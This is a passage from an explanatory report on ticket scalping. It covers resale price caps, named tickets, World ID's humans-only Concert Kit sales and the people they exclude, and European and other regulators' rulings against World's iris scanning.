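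The economists suggest checking a random sample and turning away anyone whose name doesn't match, but leave open how many people to check. Suppose a fan in the invented sale would pay 250 dollars for a ticket certain to get her in. If the venue checks one person in ten, she would still pay a reseller 225 dollars. The venue would have to check 60 per cent of the audience to bring that down to the face price of 100 dollars. If she would pay the 250 dollars on top of 200 dollars for a train and a hotel, checking a third of the audience is enough, because she has more to lose by being turned away. These figures assume that the reseller doesn't promise a refund to customers who get turned away.

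### Legal caps on resale prices

A government can make it illegal to resell tickets for a profit, as Britain plans to do. The government consulted on the idea in early 2025 and promised a draft bill in May 2026, according to the fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026). A separate bill would cover major sporting events, according to *At face value* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May.

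On 1 December the government said it would skip the draft stage and introduce the ticket bill in Parliament within weeks. Under the main terms in the culture department's announcement, *Ticket touting to be banned as Prime Minister accelerates law* (DCMS, 2026), sellers could charge no more than the original price plus unavoidable fees, and nobody could resell more tickets than the original sale allowed them to buy. The law would cap resale sites' fees. Sites, including social media companies, would have to enforce the rules or risk fines of up to 10 per cent of their global turnover. The government has estimated the plan could save fans up to 112 million pounds a year and take 37 pounds off the average resale price, according to City AM's *Ticket tout bill branded as 'not enough' as Labour confirms crackdown*.

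*UK Fast-Tracks Ticket Scalping Ban; Will US Follow?* (Houghton, 2026) describes a new US reform proposal, written by Shearer for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, that would ban resale above face price and limit ticket sites' processing fees to 10 per cent. Shearer says that high fees and resale prices cost American audiences more than 11 billion dollars a year, with 6.8 billion coming from excess fees and 4.5 billion from the net effect of resale. A resale cap without the fee cap would therefore address only about 40 per cent of the total.

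Several countries, including Ireland, France, Italy and Japan, already ban resale above face price. Rhode Island limits resale prices and fees, while Vermont allows a mark-up of 10 per cent. Shearer would make resale sites liable along with brokers, because earlier laws that targeted only brokers were easier to evade.

Capping resale at face price removes a reseller's reason to collect tickets only if everyone obeys the cap. Some people will sell privately for more, and a right to return unsold tickets makes this less risky. A reseller that sold one ticket in five privately for 250 dollars and returned the rest for the 100 dollars it paid would still make an average of 30 dollars a ticket. If false identities cost 10 cents each, it would profit most by submitting about 30,600 false entries. It would win about 885 of the 1,000 tickets and make roughly 23,500 dollars, far less than the 134,900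 dollars it could make without a cap. But fans would still be competing for the other 115 tickets and whatever the reseller returned.

A cap can also make buyers race a second time, for returned tickets. At 100 dollars, far more fans want a returned ticket than can have one, so if a resale site sells to the first buyer, the fan with the fastest agent will get it. She can then use the ticket herself without breaking any law.

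### Can the door replace an online check?

A resale cap can't replace a check for personhood, because fans who never resell also gain from extra entries. If half of the 4,000 fans had their agents enter ten times under different names, the other half's chance of a ticket would fall from 25 per cent to about 5.

Named tickets solve the problem of fans entering a ticket draw under invented names. A fan can get in only under her own name, so entering nine invented names as well lowers her chance of winning a ticket she can use. The venue still has to reject duplicate entries from the same person, but it can do so by asking for a date of birth or part of a document number, then checking ID on the night of the show. If it checks everyone and puts returned tickets back into a draw, it has little need for iris scans or any other online proof of personhood.

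The venue may still want some protection against sabotage, since someone could enter thousands of invented names and leave the seats empty. It can make this expensive by charging winners immediately and setting a refund deadline well before the show.

Privacy is a better argument for a personhood credential. With named tickets, the venue learns who attended, which some people would rather keep private. It could instead store the nullifier from each winning entry and have the winner's phone produce the same code at the door, with a face check to confirm that the phone is with its owner. The venue would know that the same person had entered the draw, without knowing her name. This would take as much work at the door as checking passports, and fans would have to enrol with an issuer first.

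The case for an online check is weaker still for clinic and visa appointments, because staff already need to know who the person is and usually have a record to compare with the booking.

### Consoles and trainers

A shop can't bind a pair of trainers to a name. It can ask the winner of a draw to collect them in person with a passport, which would limit each person to one pair about as well as an online check. But the winner can then hand the box to a reseller waiting outside, whereas a concert venue can check who uses a ticket.

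A console maker could lock each console to the buyer's account, but then honest owners couldn't resell theirs or give them away. The planned British law wouldn't help, because it covers only live events.

Unlike concert seats, more consoles can be made after they sell out, so the maker could put every customer on a waiting list, with one place per person, and deliver in order. Resellers could then profit only from people who didn't want to wait. If a buyer would pay an extra 40 dollars to get a console three months early, a reseller could add at most 40 dollars to the price. But Hakimov and colleagues warn that people join waiting lists before they need anything. In Stockholm, where the wait for a rented flat has reached 20 years, parents sign up their newborns.

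The seller of a limited run of 1,000 pairs of trainers can't check identities at an entrance, as a concert venue can, and won't be restocking. If it sets the price below what the trainers will resell for, it has to check before the draw, online or at the counter, that each entrant is a different person. Even then, some of the winners will be working for a reseller.

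## Humans-only ticket sales so far, and whom they leave out

A few artists and organisers have tried selling tickets only to verified humans. The best-known trials use World ID. In April 2026 Tools for Humanity, the company that develops World ID, released Concert Kit, which lets an artist reserve some tickets for verified humans while an ordinary ticketing company handles the sale.

*Sam Altman’s startup is hoping Jared Leto’s band will make you scan*, a San Francisco Standard article republished by Ubirata Online, describes how a humans-only sale works. The artist creates a page, chooses how strict the check should be (from a selfie up to an Orb scan), and uploads a batch of ticket codes. Each fan who passes gets a code to enter on the ticketing company's site, much as in a fan-club presale. Engadget's *Sam Altman’s ‘human verification’ company* lists Ticketmaster, Eventbrite and AXS among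 the sites that can use the codes.

World verifies the person, but the ticketing company may check only the code. Unless that company also ties the code to a named account, Tom could text his code to a reseller, which is easier than handing over his World ID. Maya could give hers to her agent just as easily. The advertisements call these tickets "humans only", but no step requires a human at the checkout, so Concert Kit works more like a per-person claim than a humans-only purchase. The ticketing company may still block Maya's agent under its own rules.

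### The sales so far

| Sale | Date | Reserved for verified humans | Check | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ricardo Arjona, Guatemala | November 2025 | Some tickets, number not stated | World ID, level not stated | None |
| "Humans Only" concert, San Francisco | 17 April 2026 | All tickets, free of charge | Orb | Nearly 1,000 people got tickets, and World blocked over 100,000 automated requests |
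| Record Store Day, Taiwan | 18 April 2026 | Some discounted tickets, number not stated | World ID, level not stated | None |
| Thirty Seconds to Mars, Germany and Britain | April 2027 | "A portion" of the tickets at five shows | Orb | Shows still to come |

The Guatemalan sale came before Concert Kit. Biometric Update reports that only World ID holders could buy the reserved tickets. World planned to extend the scheme to shows in the United States and elsewhere in Latin America, according to Bloomingbit's *World introduces 'Real Human Ticketing'*.

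The San Francisco concert was World's own promotional event, held on the day it announced Concert Kit. Funcheap's *RSVPs Open* (2026) listed ticket details for 11 a.m. and doors for 8 p.m. Anyone without a World ID had to get to an Orb in those nine hours. Each person who claimed a ticket could bring a guest. If guests didn't need a World ID, up to half of the audience was unverified.

Bruno Mars's tour does not belong in the table, although Tools for Humanity announced at the same launch event that it would use Concert Kit. Hypebeast's *Sam Altman’s Tools for Humanity Launches "Concert Kit" to Battle Ticket Scalpers* printed a statement from his management and Live Nation saying that the partnership "does not exist" and that Tools for Humanity had never approached them. Tools for Humanity then confirmed that it had no agreement with Mars. VICE's *OpenAI CEO’s Identity Verification Company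 Announced Fake Bruno Mars Partnership* (2026) suggests that someone may have confused him with Thirty Seconds to Mars.

In Taiwan, the ticketing platform Fansi Go offered World ID holders discounted tickets to a Record Store Day event. Claire (2026), in *Fansi Go ticketing platform introduces World real-person verification to combat ticket scalping*, reports that since 2023 the authorities there have dealt with more than 190 scalping cases and imposed fines of over 39 million Taiwan dollars, or about 200,000 per case. A discount is a poor test of protection against resellers because it mainly shows whether fans will verify themselves to save money.

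The offer from Thirty Seconds to Mars, Jared Leto's band, has the same problem. Metal Anarchy's *Thirty Seconds To Mars To Use Biometric Eye-Scanning Technology* (2026) reproduces the terms. A verified fan who buys a ticket gets a second one free, plus two vouchers for merchandise. In Germany, where fans can buy several tickets at once, the free one is the cheapest in the basket. According to the band's instructions, fans enter their code to claim the free ticket, so the offer may be closer to a discount than to a set of seats reserved for verified fans. The first person to sign up also wins a VIP upgrade, which rewards speed even though the scheme is meant to stop the fastest buyer from winning.

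The free ticket makes a rented claim more valuable. In the invented sale, it would raise the reseller's gain from 150 dollars to 400. Even if tickets resold for only 100 dollars, the reseller would make 100 dollars on a free one. The offer also suggests that these tickets may not be very scarce, since a band sure of selling out would have little reason to give seats away.

### What the blocked requests show

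The only result so far is from San Francisco, where Tools for Humanity says it stopped 100,000 automated requests. If they arrived between 11 a.m. and 8 p.m., one program making about three requests a second could have sent them all. The ticketing company Weeztix describes resellers who send 10,000 bots into one queue, so ten such resellers could have reached the same total with one request per bot.

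Queue-it, a company that runs online queues, reports in *Behind-the-scenes of an onsale* that it blocked more than 3 million bots in one concert sale, 30 times as many as World. It used an ordinary defence, a waiting room for invited visitors, rather than eye scans. About 138,000 of those visitors got a place in the queue. But the number of bots blocked depends mostly on how much traffic arrives and how each company counts it.

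The figure is also little evidence of what the iris check itself added. A bot without a code can't claim a ticket that requires one, so a code emailed to fan-club members would probably have stopped the same requests. The iris check matters when someone tries to collect many codes, either by enrolling twice or by paying other people for theirs. The count of 100,000 blocked requests doesn't measure how often either happened, or how many tickets were transferred before the doors opened.

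Gizmodo's *Jared Leto and Sam Altman Say They Can Thwart Ticket Scalper Bots* calls the San Francisco concert "far from proof of concept" and the 2027 tour the first proper test. That overrates the tour, because the free tickets will make its results hard to interpret.

### A fairer test

To learn whether a reserve works, the organiser has to follow the tickets after the sale. For each pool, it would count how many tickets appeared for resale, at what prices, and how many original buyers came to the show. World can't do this alone, because its part ends when the fan receives a code. Ticketing companies already keep some of these records. When a fan resells a Ticketmaster ticket on the face-value exchange CashorTrade, Ticketmaster issues the buyer a new ticket, according to Live Nation's *Ticketmaster Expands Face Value Ticket Resale with CashorTrade*. Sales on other sites would be harder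 to trace.

The pools also have to be alike, because if the reserved seats are worse or come with a free ticket, resale rates may differ for reasons unrelated to the check. The organiser could pair similar seats and toss a coin to decide which seat in each pair is reserved, with the same price and purchase limit for both.

Other resale rules can make the effect of humans-only sales hard to measure. AXS, which sells tickets to the London show, warns on its *Thirty Seconds to Mars* page that tickets resold outside its own site or the venue's may not be valid. If few London tickets turn up on other resale sites, that rule may be the reason.

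Even choosing the reserved seats by a coin toss for every pair would not show whether the reserve helps fans overall, because resellers can move from one pool to the other. Suppose a reseller would get 200 of 1,000 tickets without a reserve. If the venue reserves half of the seats, the reseller might get none of those and 200 of the other 500. The reserve would look effective, because the reseller's share would be zero in one pool and 40 per cent in the other, but the reseller would have as many tickets as before. To detect this, an artist would have to decide at random which shows on a tour have a reserve and then compare whole shows, and five dates are too few for that.

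### Identity checks without an Orb

Organisers have long linked tickets to people without scanning irises. The Glastonbury festival in England requires everyone aged 13 or over to register with a photograph before the sale and prints the photograph on the ticket. Since 2023 China has required real-name tickets for large concerts, with one ticket per identity document and an identity check at the entrance. Unlike Concert Kit, both schemes tie the ticket to the person who will use it.

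Ticketmaster checks some buyers online through a contractor, Persona, which asks for a live selfie and sometimes an official photo ID to compare it with. *Ticketmaster May Ask for a Photo ID and Selfie Before Buying Tickets* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that users worry about the personal and biometric data this collects. *Veridas biometrics added to ticketing platform to address fraud, uncontrolled resale* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a similar system in which a fan scans an identity document once and the software creates a template of the fan's face.

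Most holders of suspect accounts did not attempt Ticketmaster's check, and the company's transfer figures for Billie Eilish's tour show what happened to tickets after the sale. Ticketmaster reported both results itself, but they are more informative than World's count of blocked requests.

A seller considering an Orb check should therefore compare it with checking a selfie and a driving licence, rather than with no check at all. With the Orb, the seller doesn't learn the buyer's name, and a forged document doesn't help anyone pass the iris scan. But most fans have not yet made the trip to an Orb, so the seller has to decide whether these advantages justify asking them to.

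### Fans who can't or won't enrol

Humans-only purchases and per-person claims both depend on counting people, so both exclude anyone who can't get a credential.

Distance is the most common obstacle. Axios reported that, as of April, World was planning to put most residents of San Francisco, New York and Los Angeles within about five to ten minutes of an Orb, but many other Americans have to travel much farther. World ID has 1.1 million users in North America, fewer than one in 300 people in the United States and Canada. If the 4,000 fans in the invented sale were typical, only about a dozen would already have a World ID.

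World ID verification sites can be scarce elsewhere too. World ID started in Costa Rica with six locations nationwide, according to QCostarica's *World ID, the iris-based identity recognition, arrives in Costa Rica*. In Guatemala, World brought its first Orbs to the capital, CriptoNoticias reported. Unless World had added Orbs in other parts of the country by the time of Arjona's sale, fans outside the capital had to travel there to qualify for the reserved tickets.

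The trip to an Orb may cost a fan more than the chance of a ticket is worth. An entry in the venue's draw is worth $37.50 on average, so a fan whose fares would come to $40 is better off staying home, unless she expects to use the credential again. A reseller can avoid this cost by recruiting people who live near an Orb.

Other people live near an Orb but refuse to use it. InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома. Стартап Сема Альтмана зі сканування райдужки ока скорочує працівників* (2026) gives reluctance to hand over biometric data as one possible reason for World's slow growth. World has 18 million verified users, less than 2 per cent of the billion it set out to reach. To let these fans buy reserved tickets, a seller has to accept a second kind of credential.

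Young fans can't enrol in World ID, which is for adults, and the San Francisco concert admitted nobody under 21. A 16-year-old may be the kind of fan an artist has in mind when keeping prices low. Her father could use his claim to get her a ticket, but under a limit of one he would have none for himself. The free second ticket from Thirty Seconds to Mars would solve this only for a father with one child.

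Some people have no iris that an Orb can scan, for example because they were born without irises or have lost both eyes. The venue could accept a passport from them instead. But if it accepts passports from everyone, a person with healthy eyes can enrol both ways and get two entries. Asking for medical proof would prevent most of this, but disabled fans would then have to disclose their condition to buy a concert ticket, so it is probably better to tolerate the occasional second entry.

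### Fans who need help at the checkout

A fan who has enrolled can still be excluded, depending on the seller's rule. Suppose a blind fan has an AI agent that reads the seating plan, fills in the form and pays before the basket expires. Under a per-person claim, she enrols once and the agent does the rest. A humans-only purchase excludes her unless she can manage the site unaided, even though she is a real and distinct person like any other buyer. It also excludes a fan who can't use his hands and relies on software to click for him, if the seller can't tell that software from a bot.

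A human assistant may not solve the problem. If the venue asks for a selfie at purchase, the assistant's face won't match the fan's credential, so both of them have to be there. Taking the selfie can also be difficult for someone who can't see the screen or hold a phone steady. Ticketmaster recommends doing its whole security check on one mobile device and warns that using several devices or browser tabs may invalidate the result. That is awkward for someone whose assistive software is on a computer.

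A seller could exempt disabled buyers from a humans-only rule, but would then have to decide who qualifies during a sale that may last minutes. A per-person claim avoids this decision because it lets everyone use an agent. The seller still has to include suitable seats among the reserved tickets. The terms for Thirty Seconds to Mars exclude VIP tickets and don't mention wheelchair spaces or companion seats.

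Ticket draws can also split up families. If a mother and her three children each enter separately with a one in four chance, the chance that all four win is 1 in 256. The venue could instead treat them as a group that wins or loses together, so that each still has about a one in four chance. With per-person claims, the mother or her agent could submit all four at once, whereas a strict humans-only sale would require even a six-year-old to complete her own purchase.

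The venue also needs to know that the children exist, which World ID can't confirm. If every verified adult can buy four tickets, a reseller who wins with a rented claim makes 600 dollars instead of 150. Glastonbury's approach works better here. One buyer can order tickets for several people who have each registered, and the photographs on the tickets stop a reseller from passing them to customers instead.

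### Does an open pool make up for it?

Tiago Sada, chief product officer of Tools for Humanity, responds that World ID should be optional, and that fans who don't want one or have no Orb nearby should still be able to buy tickets. Stereogum's *Thirty Seconds To Mars Ask Fans To Scan Their Eyeballs* likewise describes the reserve as letting customers opt out while "still having a shot at a ticket".

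Landes points out in *30 Seconds to Mars Is Making Fans Scan Their Eyes*, however, that fans who decline the scan miss the free ticket as well as the reserved pool. At 100 dollars a ticket, two friends in the open pool pay 200 dollars in total, while a verified fan and her friend pay 100.

The reserve can also reduce the chance of getting a ticket in the open pool. Suppose 400 of the 4,000 fans in the invented sale can verify themselves, and a reseller submits 6,000 false entries, none of which can get into the reserve. The venue holds a draw for each pool, and each fan enters only one:

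| Tickets reserved | Chance for a verified fan | Chance for any other fan | Tickets the reseller can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 600 |
| 100 | 25% | 9.4% | 563 |
| 300 | 75% | 7.3% | 438 |

With 300 tickets in the reserve, the verified fans can expect 260 more tickets than before. About 162 of those would otherwise have gone to the reseller, and about 98 to other fans. Fans can still enter the open pool, but they now compete there with all the false entries for fewer tickets.

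A reseller who pays for each identity would probably buy fewer for a smaller pool. If it cut its false entries in proportion to the tickets left, a reserve of 100 tickets would leave the other fans with the same 10 per cent chance as before, while a reserve of 300 would lower it to 9 per cent. The reserve of 100 does no harm in this case because its share of the tickets, a tenth, matches the share of fans who can use it. An artist who wants the open pool to be a real alternative should therefore reserve no larger a share of the tickets than the share of fans who can get verified.

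Even a reserve of the right size hurts unverified fans if verified fans who miss out can try again in the open pool. The venue would struggle to prevent this, because World ID is designed not to reveal which of the venue's ordinary accounts belong to verified fans.

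## What data protection regulators decided about iris scanning

World has to keep data from the irises of everyone who has enrolled so that it can recognise someone who tries to enrol twice. Since 2024, authorities in Europe, Asia, Africa and South America have ordered the company to stop scanning, erase data or stop paying people to take part. None of these decisions concerns tickets, but several depended on the reward World gave for a scan, and a seller who reserves tickets for Orb users also offers a reward for a scan.

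### Why iris data get special protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. A company can sometimes rely on its own legitimate interests, such as preventing fraud, without asking for consent. Article 9 also bans using biometric data to identify people uniquely unless an exception applies. For a private company like World, the only realistic exception is the person's explicit consent.

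Bavaria's data protection authority, BayLDA, supervises World for the whole EU because the company's European base is there. The English version of its December 2024 decision, BayLDA (2025), gives four reasons for treating an iris code with special care. The code alone can identify a person, whereas a name usually has to be combined with an address or a date of birth. It stays the same for life, unless the person has eye surgery or loses the eye. The person can't give a false one, the way a shopper can give a false phone number to avoid sales calls. And anyone who links other information to the code can build a permanent profile of the person.

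BayLDA considers irises riskier than fingerprints because a camera can capture an eye from a distance without the person noticing. World objected that its iris codes require the Orb's high-resolution infrared images and World's own unpublished software. BayLDA answered that a capable attacker could obtain or build something similar, and that a near copy of a code would be enough to find a match.

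World's more basic defence was that it doesn't identify anyone, because it only sorts people into new and existing users and doesn't know their names. BayLDA rejected this because, under the GDPR, identifying someone means singling them out from others, with or without a name. A shop that recognises returning customers by their faces to show each of them different advertisements identifies them even if it never learns their names. This reasoning fits a purchase limit well, because a venue can refuse Maya's second entry only if the system recognises her in particular.

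Under the GDPR, valid consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the company must be able to prove it obtained consent. People must also be able to withdraw it. According to the GDPR's recitals, which explain its articles, consent isn't freely given if someone can't refuse or withdraw it without detriment.

### The orders against World

Laws outside the EU differ in detail, but most of the authorities raised similar objections:

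| Authority | Date | Main objections | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain's AEPD | March 2024 | Poor information, scans of minors, no way to withdraw consent | Stop collecting data for three months |
| Portugal's CNPD | March 2024 | Scans of minors, poor information, no way to erase data | Stop collecting data for 90 days |
| Hong Kong's privacy commissioner | May 2024 | Excessive collection, long retention, poor information | Stop scanning |
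| Bavaria's BayLDA | December 2024 | No consent to storage, no way to erase data, weak security | Erase stored data, obtain explicit consent, offer erasure |
| Brazil's ANPD | January 2025 | Payment interferes with free consent | Stop paying for scans |
| Kenya's High Court | May 2025 | Consent obtained by inducement, no adequate risk assessment | Erase the data within seven days |
| Indonesia's communications ministry | May 2025 | Irregular registration as an online service | Registration suspended |
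| Colombia's SIC | October 2025 | Defects in consent and information | Close the operation and erase the data |
| Philippines' NPC | October 2025 | Payment interferes with free consent, poor information | Stop processing data |
| Thailand's data protection committee | November 2025 | Payment in exchange for scans | Stop scanning and erase the data |

South Korea also imposed a fine, which BlockTempo reports was 1.1 billion won for illegally collecting and transferring the iris data of about 30,000 people. Indonesia's ministry objected to how the company had registered, so its action is weak evidence of its position on biometrics.

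Spain issued its order before Bavaria finished its investigation, using an urgent GDPR procedure that lets a national authority protect its own residents for up to three months. Spain in English's *Spain puts temporary ban on Worldcoin eyeball scans, over privacy concerns* (2024) reports that the order covered all of the company's collection of personal data in the country. According to the law firm Letslaw, the National Court upheld the order because it found that protecting people's data outweighed the company's interests. In June 2024 the company made a binding commitment to stay closed in Spain. It told BayLDA that it regarded its withdrawal from Spain and Portugal as temporary.

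Hong Kong's commissioner investigated Worldcoin by making ten covert visits to six premises and then entering with court warrants, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Hong Kong orders crypto project Worldcoin to halt operations in city* (2024).

BayLDA's decision has the widest reach, but its main orders have not yet taken effect. Once the decision becomes definitive, the company will have a week to erase the data it collected between July 2023 and December 2024, a month to offer users a way to erase their data, and two months to obtain explicit consent. Until it has done the last two, it must stop comparing new applicants with stored data. BayLDA (2024) said in a press release that the company had announced it would sue. No ruling on the suit appears to have come out by December 2026.

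The company would pay 440,000 euros in penalties if it missed every deadline in the decision, a small sum for a company of its size. BayLDA also reserved the right to impose fines separately.

In Brazil, the authority rejected the company's appeal in February 2025 and kept the ban on payment in place.

### Payment and free consent

World gave people cryptocurrency after a successful scan. Brazil's authority reasoned that money can interfere with a free decision, especially for people in need. Its order let the company keep scanning people it did not pay. Kenya's High Court likewise treated the cryptocurrency as an inducement that undermined consent.

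BayLDA was more cautious and left open whether the reward invalidated people's consent to the scan. It did write that the reward, the permanent storage and the lack of any way to withdraw together gave the impression that the Worldcoin Foundation, then responsible for the data, wanted to buy people's iris codes. EU law does not treat personal data as a commodity. BayLDA's finding against the company rests on the storage after the scan, to which nobody had consented.

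The company answered that joining is voluntary. BayLDA accepted that people choose to go to an Orb, but said that they no longer had a choice once they had registered, because they could not get their data back.

AEPD (2026), the Spanish authority's warning to the company behind World, reproduces a January letter in which Tools for Humanity says it will replace tokens in Spain with benefits linked to local or online services and digital subscriptions. This change would satisfy an authority that objected only to cryptocurrency, but it is unlikely to satisfy one that followed Brazil's reasoning, which depends on how strongly the reward influences people. The new benefits could easily include concert tickets.

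### Information and children

World's consent form divided the use of an iris code into two stages. In what the company called active comparison, the software compares an applicant's code with those already stored. In passive comparison, it keeps that code and compares later applicants' codes with it. The form asked for consent only to active comparison, which ends when the Orb reports a successful registration. For passive comparison, which could last decades, the company relied on its legitimate interest in preventing fraud.

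BayLDA found this misleading. Someone who ticks a consent box will assume she can change her mind. Under this form, Maya could withdraw her consent only between ticking the box and standing in front of the Orb, a period of a few minutes to a few days. The first screen also left out who was responsible for the data and what the company would use it for.

Hong Kong's privacy commissioner found that the company had not provided its privacy notice and consent form in Chinese.

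By 2026 World had published new policies, but the AEPD was still dissatisfied. It searched the company's privacy policy, an annex on legal bases and its biometric retention policy. It could not find the legal basis for using biometric data, the exception to the ban that the company relied on, or an explanation of how people could exercise their rights over these data. World could fix all of this by improving its documents, without changing the technology.

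Regulators in Spain and Portugal objected in 2024 that the company had scanned minors. At the time of BayLDA's investigation, users had to confirm in the app that they were at least 18, and a later version asked again when they booked an appointment. A minor could pass both checks by lying. BayLDA postponed its judgement on these safeguards, and AEPD told the company in 2026 to make sure its age check met the GDPR's requirements.

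Reserving tickets for verified humans could make this problem worse, because many teenagers who have little use for a digital identity would badly want to see a popular band.

### Keeping and erasing iris codes

From July 2023 to May 2024, World stored iris codes as plain text in one central database. BayLDA reprimanded World for weak security. For most of that time, the app told users that they could not delete their codes, because anyone who deleted theirs could register again.

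The company then offered deletion from 2 April to 8 May 2024. After that, it deleted its database of plain codes, which it had converted into split records that reveal nothing on their own. It withdrew the deletion option because it considered the split records anonymous. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so if the company is correct, users have no right under it to have the split records erased.

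BayLDA examined the first version of this system, which split each iris code between two parties rather than the three in the design that Bloemen and colleagues published. The two parties, Tools for Humanity and a subsidiary of the Worldcoin Foundation, both worked under the foundation's instructions and stored their halves with the same cloud provider, Amazon. They also received each newcomer's whole code before splitting it. BayLDA compared the arrangement to one company keeping two databases under two employees. The foundation pointed to contracts that forbade combining the halves and set penalties for doing so, but BayLDA noted that the foundation could waive those penalties.

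It therefore classed the split records as pseudonymous at most. Pseudonymous data can be linked to a person using information held elsewhere, and the GDPR covers them in full.

World has since removed several of these weaknesses. According to Biometric Update's *World does not comply with GDPR, says German regulator*, the company's chief privacy officer, Damien Kieran, said the decision concerned methods it had abandoned and that the system now divides each code into three pieces. In its letter to AEPD, the company calls the current version Anonymized Multi-Party Computation and says it anonymises the data once they leave the Orb. The foundation no longer handles data, and users keep their images on their phones.

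These changes answer the objection that World could easily put a code back together, if independent organisations hold the pieces and none acts on World's instructions. BayLDA said its view might differ if an independent third party controlled part of the data.

But BayLDA also had an argument that doesn't depend on whether the codes can be restored from their pieces. The system calculates the similarity between a newcomer and each stored record from the separate pieces, then accepts or rejects that person, so it recognises people without ever restoring a code. BayLDA considered it a contradiction to process data in order to single people out and then claim that the data do not relate to identifiable people. No way of splitting the codes can meet this objection, because the system has to recognise Maya when she comes back in order to limit her to one account.

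World calls data "anonymous" if nobody can read them or find out whose they are. BayLDA also requires that nobody can use them to tell one person from another. Kieran complained to Euronews (2024) that without a clear definition of anonymisation, companies lose perhaps their most powerful tool for protecting privacy. He has a point about incentives, because companies have less reason to split a code carefully if the law treats the result exactly like a code in plain text.

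A later ruling gives World some support. In September 2025, in a case about the creditors of a failed Spanish bank, the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data can be personal data for one organisation and not for another, depending on whether each has realistic means of identifying the people concerned. A university that stored one piece of each code, meaningless on its own, might benefit from this ruling. Tools for Humanity, which says it is now solely responsible for Orb data from Spanish users, would find the ruling harder to rely on because it arranges the comparison and acts on the result.

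In 2026, AEPD took a position similar to BayLDA's, but stated it more tentatively. It wrote that the iris code appeared to be biometric data, because its purpose is to confirm that a person is unique and has not registered before. It also doubted that users control the data on their phones, because "your device" seemed in practice to mean the company's app on the device, and people can reach their data only through that app.

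Spain's data regulator warned World's iris scan operator on 13 February, days before World planned to reopen in Barcelona, according to PPC Land's *Spain's data regulator warns World's iris scan operator over GDPR risks* (2026). The GDPR allows such a warning when planned processing may breach the rules, even if the authority's information is incomplete, so the warning is not a finding that the company broke the law. The warning still led the company to postpone its return by 16 February, according to MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026).

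### Whether World needs to keep the data

BayLDA also considered whether World's legitimate interests could justify permanent storage without consent. A company can use this justification only if it has a legitimate interest, needs the data to pursue it, and shows that users' rights don't outweigh it.

World wanted to avoid paying the same person twice. BayLDA replied that temporary storage would be enough for this. The cryptocurrency was worth about $2 a coin, so few people would try to make a living by registering repeatedly if they had to wait each time.

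Online services also had an interest in keeping out people they had banned. Someone who erased her iris code could enrol again, get a new nullifier and return unrecognised. BayLDA suggested that World ask the connected services, before erasing a code, whether any of them had banned that user. World could then keep the codes of banned users and erase the rest. Storing everyone's code permanently would put every user under general suspicion.

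Erasure causes a similar problem in a ticket draw, though BayLDA did not consider that case. Suppose the venue's draw is open for a week. Maya enters on Monday, erases her data on Tuesday, then enrols and enters again on Wednesday with a new nullifier. If she can repeat this every two days, she can enter three or four times.

The venue can prevent this without keeping anyone's iris data permanently, by accepting only credentials issued before the draw opened. Maya could enter with her old credential but not her new one, and since she can hold only one at a time, she would get one entry. But fans who hear about the concert on the day couldn't enrol for it. World could instead delay each erasure until any open draw had closed, but it would have to find out which draws the person had entered.

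Limits that cover several sales are harder to reconcile with a right to erasure. If reserved tickets were capped at two a year, someone could restart her count by having her data erased and enrolling again. To prevent this, World would have to keep her iris code for up to a year after she asked for it to be erased.

A ticket also gives people a stronger reason to cheat than a 2-dollar coin does. Some would wait a few weeks to enrol again if they could gain 150 dollars, so a seller has a better argument than World had for storing the data longer. But under Article 9, no commercial reason can replace explicit consent for biometric data.

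AEPD said that a company that wants to use biometrics has to consider whether a less intrusive method, including one without biometrics, would work equally well. It also said that searching for a person among everyone's records needs a much stronger justification than comparing her with her own stored record, because the search affects many more people. World's duplicate check is a search of this more intrusive kind. Splitting the codes makes the search safer but doesn't show that it is necessary.

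Sellers of concert tickets and trainers often have such an alternative, because staff can check passports at the door or the counter. Using an Orb is easiest to justify when the good is digital and nobody meets the buyer.

### When the reward is a ticket

The regulators' decisions cover only cryptocurrency and World's own service. The discussion below applies their reasoning to ticket sales, and a court might disagree.

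A resellable ticket is close to a cash payment. If 150 dollars in cryptocurrency would pressure someone who is short of money, a guaranteed ticket that she can resell at a profit of 150 dollars should too. The pressure is weaker if she can't resell the ticket, because then only people who want to see the show have a reason to accept.

For devoted fans, though, a ticket may distort the decision to be scanned more than money does. Someone who turned down World's tokens lost nothing and could earn the same amount elsewhere. If every ticket is reserved for Orb users, a fan who refuses the scan can't see the concert, whatever the artist charges. Under the GDPR, authorities must look closely at any contract that depends on consent to data use the contract doesn't require. A concert doesn't require an iris scan, so selling tickets this way would probably be unlawful in the EU.

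An artist could rightly argue that a fair draw requires some check that each entrant is a different person, but that requirement doesn't justify iris scanning in particular.

The free second ticket from Thirty Seconds to Mars raises the issue in a milder form, because fans who refuse the scan can still buy tickets. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, says in its guidelines on video surveillance that biometric checks must come with an alternative "without restraints or additional cost". One of its examples is a concert hall with face recognition, which must have a separate entrance where visitors can scan a ticket instead. The offer looks doubtful in Germany by that standard, since fans who avoid the Orb have to pay for the second ticket.

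The band could reasonably reply that the board's guidance on consent allows some incentives, as long as the company can show that people still chose freely. A few euros off a record, like the discount in Taiwan, might well be allowed. The band could also cite a 2023 case about Meta, in which the EU's Court of Justice said that users who refuse to have their data processed may have to pay "an appropriate fee" for an equivalent service.

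That fee, however, was meant to cover the advertising income Meta would lose when users refused. A band loses nothing comparable if a fan proves who she is with a passport instead. It could perhaps charge her what the passport check costs, which might be a dollar or two, but not the price of a ticket.

### An equal route without a scan

If fans can get the same tickets on the same terms without a scan, those who choose the Orb give up nothing by doing so, and their consent is much more likely to be freely given. An open pool with no identity check doesn't provide equal terms. In the earlier example, with 400 verified fans and 6,000 false entries in the open pool, all fans would have the same chance only if the reserve held 40 tickets. That chance would be 10 per cent, the same as with no reserve.

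The reserve is useful only because it gives verified fans better odds, and those same odds pressure fans to have their irises scanned. The venue has to let people into the reserve by another kind of check, such as a passport, to keep the benefit without the pressure.

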